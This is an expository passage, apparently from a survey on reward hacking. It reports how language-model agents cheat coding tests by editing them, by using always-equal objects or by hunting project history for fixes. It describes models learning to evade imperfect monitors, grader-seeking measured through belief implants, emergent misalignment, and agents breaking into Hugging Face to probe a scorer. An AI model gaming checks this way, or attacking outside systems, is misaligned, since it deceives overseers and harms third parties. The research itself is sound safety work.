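In 2016, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But human graders can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

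### Closing loopholes one at a time

Researchers found two loopholes in a project based on StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They built a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier, and rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shield. In one loophole, agents facing enemies whose shields grow back let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemies. For example, if an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it at once earns 100, but stripping its shield five times earns 250. The regrowing shields had the same effect as the boat's reappearing targets.

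In other training runs, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought fairly competently. The agents' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. The researchers closed this loophole by changing what happened at the boundary. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward.

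Dharna and colleagues write in one place that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls the agents escaping during the first experiments, when they received no extra rewards to guide them, so the order is uncertain. If Foerster is right, a better reward would probably not have been enough, since agents that earned nothing for damaging shields still found the gap at the boundary.

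Closing one loophole moves the learner to the next-best strategy, which may be another exploit. Suppose that the intended strategy earns a reward of 100 and three exploits earn 300, 200 and 150. If the designer closes the first exploit, the best remaining strategy is the one that earns 200. The intended strategy becomes the best only when all three exploits are closed. In practice, the comparison depends on how much the learner can currently earn from the intended strategy. If it is still unskilled and can earn only 40 that way, it will also favor an exploit that earns 50.

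A learner may also find more exploits as it improves. The hide-and-seek hiders, for instance, later learned to push a ramp through the wall of the enclosed arena by hitting a corner at the right angle. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that, for language models, checks before training miss leaks that surface after tens of updates because they test the environment only against the initial model.

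*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run during which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments, even though they had audited the environments beforehand. Some environments leaked the answer, for example by leaving a later, corrected version of a program in its stored history. Others were missing instructions or files, so not every fix closed an exploit.

### Tests that a model can read, edit or not see

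Coding models often train on tasks with automatic *tests*, short programs that check whether the model's code gives the right output. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit the difference between the two. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct count for a certain input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. They instructed the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so any model that passed had cheated.

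By default, models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. On repair jobs from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated in 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or produced an object that compared as equal to anything.

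Zhong and colleagues then changed the access rules for the repair jobs:

- When the model couldn't see the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But the model also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests clarify what a vague description leaves open.
- When the model could read the tests but not change them, its honest performance recovered. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It couldn't stop a model from writing code to fit the tests it had read.

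Other rules also affected how often models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85% of the time under looser instructions, but 1% and 33% of the time, respectively, under the strictest ones. On the repair jobs, letting models flag a task for a human and stop reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models submit repeatedly and get feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%, while honest success rose from 80% to 83%.

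Newer models still cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* covers an evaluation by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. These evaluations use different tasks and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show whether models have become more honest since 2025.

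### Habits that models bring from training

Because a model's parameters do not change during an evaluation, *ImpossibleBench* shows how trained models respond to different rules about tests, but not what models would learn if they were trained under those rules.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for signs of earlier training by removing the opportunity to cheat. He gave nine models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Later versions of a public project usually contain the fix, so Gui deleted them from the stored history, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. The models had to propose a fix from the code they were given.

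Nearly every model looked for the existing fix anyway. Typically, a model first made an honest attempt. When this stalled, it searched the project's history for later versions, then the raw storage beneath that history, and finally the rest of the disk. On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a benchmark, and that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier date. It searched for leftovers, tried the network, found nothing and went back to its own analysis. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made no such searches, apart from one query about installed software that Gui considers ordinary engineering.

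The models seldom searched on easy tasks, and none searched when asked to correct a malformed email address. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results may be compatible, because honest work in Gui's tasks was less likely to succeed as difficulty rose, which made searching for the answer more attractive. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work could never pass, and greater difficulty mainly made the code harder to understand, which could hinder cheating too.

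Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. Two other reports make this plausible. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied fixes from a project's history in both training and evaluation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that obtained newer copies of the software to find the fix. The Flash version of MiMo-V2.6 was also one of the models that searched in Gui's cleaned environment. But Gui didn't train any models, so he can't rule out other causes. For example, models could have learned the habit from text written by human programmers, who also check whether someone has already fixed a bug. Gui also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which were incompatible with his software.

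Wu and Tang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, under two sets of rules. Both sets gave a reward of 0.5 for code that ran and a further 3 if it passed every test, but only one allowed the model to rewrite the tests. Nothing in the model's instructions suggested doing this.

When they could edit the tests, both models went through the same three stages. For about ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests still contained checks that their own code couldn't pass. They then tried honest solutions, with little success on medium and hard problems. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message, and from then on they mostly cheated.

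The return to cheating depended on how much reward the models could get without it. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each update. The lower this limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, so training cannot explain all of this behavior, but it made a large difference to how often they did so in the end. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adds that earlier training in good conduct may not prevent such cheating. In that study, gpt-oss-20b was first trained to follow written rules or values, then trained by reinforcement on coding tasks with loopholes. It still learned to cheat, including on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

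### Fixing the reward or the environment

A designer can change what they reward the agent for, if a better measure is available. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, a programmer rewarded an agent playing a Pokémon game for seeing new screens, so that it would explore. The agent stayed in one spot to watch moving water and flowers, which constantly produced slightly different screens. A stricter definition of "new" solved the problem. In NetHack, designers can easily detect when an agent reaches the real goal, but agents reach it too rarely to learn from it. MONA, described earlier, shortens the learner's horizon instead.

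Wu and Tang's results let us compare fixing the environment with penalising cheating. Wu and Tang gave every trained model in the table access to the tests when measuring cheating, but not when measuring how many problems it solved. For the penalty, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each attempt exploited the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: problems solved |
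|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Editable tests, penalty for detected cheating | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Models that could not cheat in training rarely cheated later when they could. They also solved more problems, since cheating had never replaced honest practice. The comparison favours the environment fix, though, because Wu and Tang knew exactly where the loophole was. They acknowledge that the tests are usually simple to protect, and they left them open to study what happens.

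Fixing the environment can also reduce exploits by models that are already trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that stricter limits on files and on the scoring program reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, averaged over several models. The share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

A designer could instead remove the tasks on which models cheat, or ignore the attempts that involve cheating. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* explains how both options reduce what the model can learn. Many training methods have the model make several attempts at each task and reinforce those that score above the average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task, of which two cheat and score 1 and six fail and score 0. If the designer discards the two that cheated, the remaining scores are all 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. If the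 designer removes the task, the training set loses a hard problem. The paper proposes repairing the environment during training while leaving the score of the attempt that revealed the loophole unchanged. The exploit then stops working in later attempts, and because revealing it did not lower the score, the model gains nothing by hiding what it is doing.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

A penalty can work even when the designer doesn't know how to close a loophole, but it needs a *monitor*, a program or model that recognises cheating. How good the monitor has to be depends on how much the model can earn honestly. Suppose, in Wu and Tang's setting, that a model's code always runs and that it solves a share q of the problems. Honest work then earns 0.5 + 3q on average, and successful cheating earns 3.5. If the monitor catches a share d of the cheating and each detection costs P, honest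 work earns more when

d × P > 3 × (1 − q)

With a penalty of 3, the monitor has to catch more than 40% of the cheating if the model can solve 60% of the problems, and more than 85% if the model can solve only 15%. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large software projects. Monitoring may therefore be weakest on complex tasks, where honest work is also least likely to succeed.

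A higher penalty can make up for a monitor that misses cheating at random, but not for one that always misses the same kind, because that kind is never penalised. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a penalty on a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model submits its solution together with the test that checks it, so it can cheat by altering the test. The experiment penalised any cheating it detected, using reliable information about whether each solution was correct or a hack. Cheating fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. In real training, such information is often missing.

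Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a monitor that recognised only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. When penalised for this, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped doing it altogether. But it more often deleted the check that each number appears only once, which the monitor did not detect. This exploit rose from 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning to about 26%, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

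In a simpler task from the same study, a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. It earns 1 for the right answer plus an unintended 0.1 for each use of "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". Without a penalty, one use of either word raises the reward to 1.1. When detected uses are penalised, "indeed" still earns 1.1 and a plain answer earns 1, so the model learns to say "indeed" every time. Penalties for detected misconduct can therefore teach a learner to conceal it.

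Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without changing the reward. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags change only one set, which the researchers delete after training. Because the monitor never affects the reward, the model gains nothing by evading it. Before the deletion, up to 38% of the trained model's attempts at the number puzzle used tests that always pass. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. The method also trained the remaining parameters on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat, so it still needed an environment without that loophole.

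## What rewards leave open about a system's aims

Even if a designer closes every loophole and the learner does exactly what the designer wants in training, the designer knows only what the learner does, not what it aims at. An *aim* here means whatever a system's behaviour keeps bringing about when its circumstances change. Two people may take the same train every morning, one to reach her office and the other to have breakfast at the café next door. Their journeys look the same until a public holiday closes the office and only the second person takes the train.

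Situations that training didn't include can show which aim an AI system learned. In a simple case, the CoinRun agents ran past the coin after it was moved.

### Several aims in one environment

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem exactly. Let U be the reward in training, and let Ũ be some other measure of success. A training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, under every condition that training includes,

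the set of strategies that maximise U = the set of strategies that maximise Ũ

They call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. In their example, a system learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. Even if every label is right, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Suppose training uses 1,000 pieces of code, and the system later judges 100 more with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

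| Code | Right answers if the system reports correctness | Right answers if it predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 examples with subtle faults | 100 | 0 |

Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Suppose a training method could produce any system that is optimal under the training conditions, and the training environment does not distinguish the reward from another aim that would earn very little of that reward elsewhere. The method may then produce a system that skilfully pursues the other aim in new situations. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

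Imperfect grading makes this problem worse. Suppose that the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, which occurs in 2% of the training examples. A system that reports whether the work is correct then earns the reward 98% of the time, while one that predicts the engineer's judgement earns it every time. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped agents learn the intended aim, but here the 2% of examples with the overlooked fault favour the wrong aim. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a grader makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal in training will predict the grader instead of honestly giving the answer it considers most probable. If the grader makes no mistakes in training, training no longer favours predicting the grader, but the rewards still fit both aims if the grader would make a mistake on some case outside training.

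These theorems establish what can happen, but not how likely it is. They assume a training method that favours no optimal system over another, which isn't true of real methods. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that when two strategies earn the same reward, the policy gradient favours the one that is initially more likely. One aim may also be easier to learn than another. The impossibility result covers only methods that depend on the system's behaviour, so researchers might still do better by giving feedback on what happens inside the model.

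### The argument from evolution

Evolution is the best-known example of a selection process whose products don't pursue what it selects for. Natural selection favours *inclusive fitness*, which roughly measures how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, including through its relatives. Hardly anyone tries to maximise this. People want sweet food, sex and company, which tended to go along with inclusive fitness where their ancestors lived. Sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit, and sex led to children. People now have sweets and contraception, but they still want sweetness and sex even where neither helps them reproduce. The argument is that an AI system trained on a reward could likewise come to pursue things that only accompanied the reward in training.

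Ancestral environments were largely ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense. Without contraception, a creature that wants sex has about as many offspring as one that wants descendants, and the first doesn't need to understand that sex produces offspring.

Contraception separates the two aims, so selection could in principle correct the mismatch. Suppose people inherit these wants completely, and those who want descendants now have four children each while the others have two. If 1% of the population wants descendants at the start, that group will become the majority in about seven generations, or roughly two centuries. The contraceptive pill has existed for less than three generations. An AI model whose parameters stay fixed after release gets no such correction unless its developer trains it again.

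Critics can object to comparing training with natural selection, because selection shapes behaviour less directly. It changes genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own experience. Many human wants form during that learning, which receives no signal about inclusive fitness. Training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, and does so after every batch of attempts. On this view, training is more like the way a person's tastes develop over a lifetime.

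A related objection is that our ancestors couldn't have aimed at inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until W. D. Hamilton defined it in 1964. A language model has read a great deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't have to rely on a crude substitute such as sweetness. This is a serious difference, but the model has also read about tests, graders and rewards, so it could learn to aim at those as well.

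Unlike evolution, designers can look ahead and add training cases in which two aims would lead to different behavior. Humans have also done fairly well by evolution's standard, since there are more than eight billion of them and many want children for their own sake.

Despite these objections, human evolution still shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want other things. But it is a single case with its own peculiar mechanism, so it is weak evidence of how often this will happen in AI training or what a trained system would want instead.

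### What a reward strengthens

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) relies only on this narrower conclusion. Turner argues against a common assumption that a capable reinforcement learner would come to want reward above all else. He thinks of reward as an event in training that strengthens the steps that led to it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot recognises a piece of rubbish, picks it up and moves towards the bin. The press triggers an update that makes those steps more likely in similar situations. None of the steps involved the button, so the update doesn't make the robot want someone to press it. The robot may later work out that it could change its own habits by pressing the button. If it has come to care about tidying up, it has a reason not to press the button, because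 the change might stop it from tidying.

Turner argues that selecting for systems that collect a lot of reward doesn't show that they will aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot works in a blue room, every reward comes with blue walls, but few people would expect it to become obsessed with them. He also rejects the argument that systems will seek reward because some methods are proven to converge to an optimal strategy. Those proofs require the learner to try every action, including seizing the button, but a real system that did this would soon destroy itself.

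Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning agents support part of this argument. They kept trying to exploit a flaw even though doing so lost them reward. High reward was in some sense the purpose of their training, but they didn't behave as if it was their own purpose.

Turner did describe one way in which reward could become an aim. If a system is already thinking about reward when it takes an action that succeeds, the update strengthens that thinking too. He expected any resulting interest in reward to be secondary, but noted that he had not analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models, and that a wide range of tasks might favour thinking about reward. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that helps with only one kind can be strengthened by 1% of the attempts, while asking what the grader will check could help with every kind.

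Language models now train under both of these conditions, and some of them think about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several reports of this. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

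### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Such signs don't show how much a model's choices depend on what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this directly. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers made models believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what users wanted.

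Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of the model to predict these documents and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate.

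The documents had to mention both parties, because in early trials that mentioned only one, the models drew conclusions about the other. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style of code, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

The measure compares how often the two copies do the same thing:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

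A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

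| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Compared with believing that the grader rewarded honesty, believing that it rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late checkpoint usually went against the leadership in both conditions, whether by breaking its promise or by keeping it.

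The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed because of the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. This gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

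Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, with conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. As the run went on, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three, while their influence relative to one another changed little. This suggests that the later checkpoints were more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests but weaker or uncertain on the other two.

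To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the gaps would identify it. They did, except in the case of a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but differences between the documents could also make the grader's influence look stronger than it is. Comparing checkpoints avoids much of this problem, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents.

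Learning to cheat seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the trained models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

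All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of broken promises don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. A small gap could mean that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. A future model might also show a small gap because it recognised that someone had implanted a belief and hid its real preferences.

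These results fit Turner's account of how reward works but weaken his forecast of what it produces. If reward strengthens the thinking that precedes it, training a model that thinks about its grader should strengthen that thinking too. But the results don't show that the late checkpoint would pass Turner's test for wanting reward, which is to reliably prefer reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a way to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

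Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than the habit of running right in CoinRun, which researchers could correct by moving the coin. A reward-seeker follows the reward wherever the designer moves it, so it does well in every new training case. It loses reward only when it misjudges what the grader will reward, and more training may then just improve its judgement. Its behaviour differs from what the designer wants when the grader makes a mistake or when there is no grader.

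### When reward hacking spreads

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when answering questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to wider misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

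In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread from reward hacking in a realistic reinforcement-learning setting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Models that learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved in other ways. Further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations removed the misconduct from tests that looked like conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

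MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the models during training that the hack was permitted, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models could still earn reward by hacking, but wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train its Claude models. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character in general. Rewarding a forbidden hack may therefore strengthen other bad tendencies too, while rewarding a permitted one strengthens little beyond the hack. If this is right, the same reward for the same act can leave a model with different tendencies, depending on what the act meant in its context.

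*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar results. Misconduct rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to hack. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that never hacked. The study also tried replacing the permission with a belief. Much as Højmark and colleagues did, it used synthetic documents to train models to believe that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The models expressed this belief far more often than before, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but it didn't prevent the wider misconduct. The beliefs a model expresses may therefore affect training less than an instruction present at every attempt.

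Dubiński and colleagues found in April 2026 that inoculation and two other remedies can hide misconduct instead of removing it. One of the other remedies is to mix the bad training data with harmless data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer to a user who complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When they trained the model on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

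The other remedy is to train on harmless data afterwards. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the same coding prompt, though this was about ten times its rate on ordinary questions.

An inoculation prompt, which permits bad behavior during training, can later trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to answer this way. When they later gave it the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a different experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, under a prompt about playing unexpected characters. Most of the trained models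 nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that prompt, and rarely or never did without it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which shows that triggers can be hard to guess.

Training that never includes a trigger can leave in place the behaviour that the trigger sets off, as with the multiple-choice models that kept choosing option A outside mathematics.

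Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale training on written examples, not reinforcement learning. Anthropic's training probably reduces the problem because its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Training on a model's own attempts roughly halved the effect in the trivia experiment. When Dubiński and colleagues included reasoning in the training examples for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the permission prompt, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment without reasoning. Inoculation may therefore leave less hidden misconduct in real training than in these tests, but finding no misconduct on ordinary questions can't confirm that.

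### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents had set out to steal solutions to the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, along with the messages agents sent one another. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many also had tasks that were impossible to solve in the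 intended way because of errors in the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she too had assumed the agents wanted the answers.

The agents had inferred the extra check from a paper about the test, but OpenAI's version did not include it. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Much of what they did thus appears to have depended on a false belief about the scorer, and Højmark and colleagues set out to measure this kind of dependence.

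However, the wish for a high score doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help others. METR reports that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. There was also so much of this reasoning that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable.

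The Decoder reported that METR had urged AI companies to find out what motives lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. METR later investigated the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack, but the agreed scope excluded how training had produced those motives.

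## Predicting the outcome before training

Training a system to find out what it will do takes a lot of computation. In a small environment, a designer can instead solve the Bellman equation to find the optimal strategy. This is impractical in large environments, and a trained system may not follow the optimal strategy anyway. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need less information and make narrower predictions.

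| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | which variables affect which others, and what earns reward | the variables an optimal strategy could gain by controlling |
| Power-seeking theorems | the outcomes that each choice leaves open | the choice that is best under most rewards |
| SimHack | records of earlier training runs on the same problems | when reward hacking will take over |
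| Latent policy gradients | the goals used in each stage of training | what the system will pursue in new situations |

### Tracing paths to the reward

A *causal influence diagram* represents an environment as a set of variables, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. One variable is the learner's decision, and one or more are its rewards. Arrows into the decision show what the learner knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a learner with an optimal strategy can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward.

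One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Two paths lead from its decision to its reward:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The second path may give the system an incentive to change what users think. Suppose it shows a user ten posts, either all balanced or all inflammatory. The user clicks on a balanced post 30% of the time and on an inflammatory one 20% of the time. But the first inflammatory post changes the user's opinions, and from then on the user clicks on such posts 60% of the time. Ten balanced posts get 3 clicks on average, while ten inflammatory ones get 0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.6, so the best strategy is to inflame the user.

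Everitt and colleagues propose cutting the path by changing the reward. A separate model, trained beforehand, predicts how often the user would click if their opinions had not changed, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of real ones. Ten balanced posts still earn 3, but ten inflammatory ones now earn only 2. The user's later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them.

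Cutting the path removes the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions, but they may still change. If this user had clicked on inflammatory posts 40% of the time from the start, ten of them would earn 4 predicted clicks, so the recommender would show them. The user's opinions would then change as a side effect, which the rule is designed to leave out.

The path can reopen if the designer retrains the click model on users who have already seen the recommender's posts, because their changed opinions then affect the predictions and, through them, the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The loan experiment with MONA, described earlier, went wrong in a similar way when the researchers based approval on the later loan decision, which restored a path from the rewritten application to the reward.

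The same diagrams show what an optimal strategy will respond to. In another example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, while gender is assumed to affect neither. The best predictions therefore change with race, even though race is not an input to the model, but they need not change with gender. Hiding the school from the model removes the influence of race but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. A designer who wants a system to respond to something, such as a shutdown button, can also use the diagram to check whether the system has an incentive to do so.

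An earlier version of the method, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted an incentive for every variable that an agent would gain from setting at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized this definition for overstating an agent's incentives by including events it can't bring about. For example, the recommender would gain from choosing the user's original opinions, but it can't, because they formed before it showed any posts.

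The rule has been proved in both directions. If a diagram has no path through a variable, no choice of numbers can create an incentive to control that variable. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would create an incentive, and the real numbers may not. For example, if the first inflammatory post had raised the later click rate only from 20% to 25%, balanced posts would have remained best. The diagrams also can't measure how strong an incentive is or compare two incentives, and they are poorly suited to causal links that change over time.

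Everitt and colleagues support the method with proofs and worked examples, not with trained systems. The method also depends on a correct diagram. Designers know many of the arrows because they built the system, but if they miss one, the diagram may not show the path that matters. An accidental gap in the software, such as the unguarded boundary in the StarCraft experiment, would probably not have appeared in anyone's diagram.

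### Counting the rewards that favour each choice

Some predictions don't require knowing the reward. Suppose a learner at a fork can go left to a single end state, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. It stays in its end state forever, and only its long-run average reward counts. If the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each has the same chance of being the highest. Three of them lie to the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99%.

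This depends on a long horizon. If γ is 0, the learner compares only the rewards of the next two states, the end state on the left and the junction on the right. If those rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each direction is better half the time.

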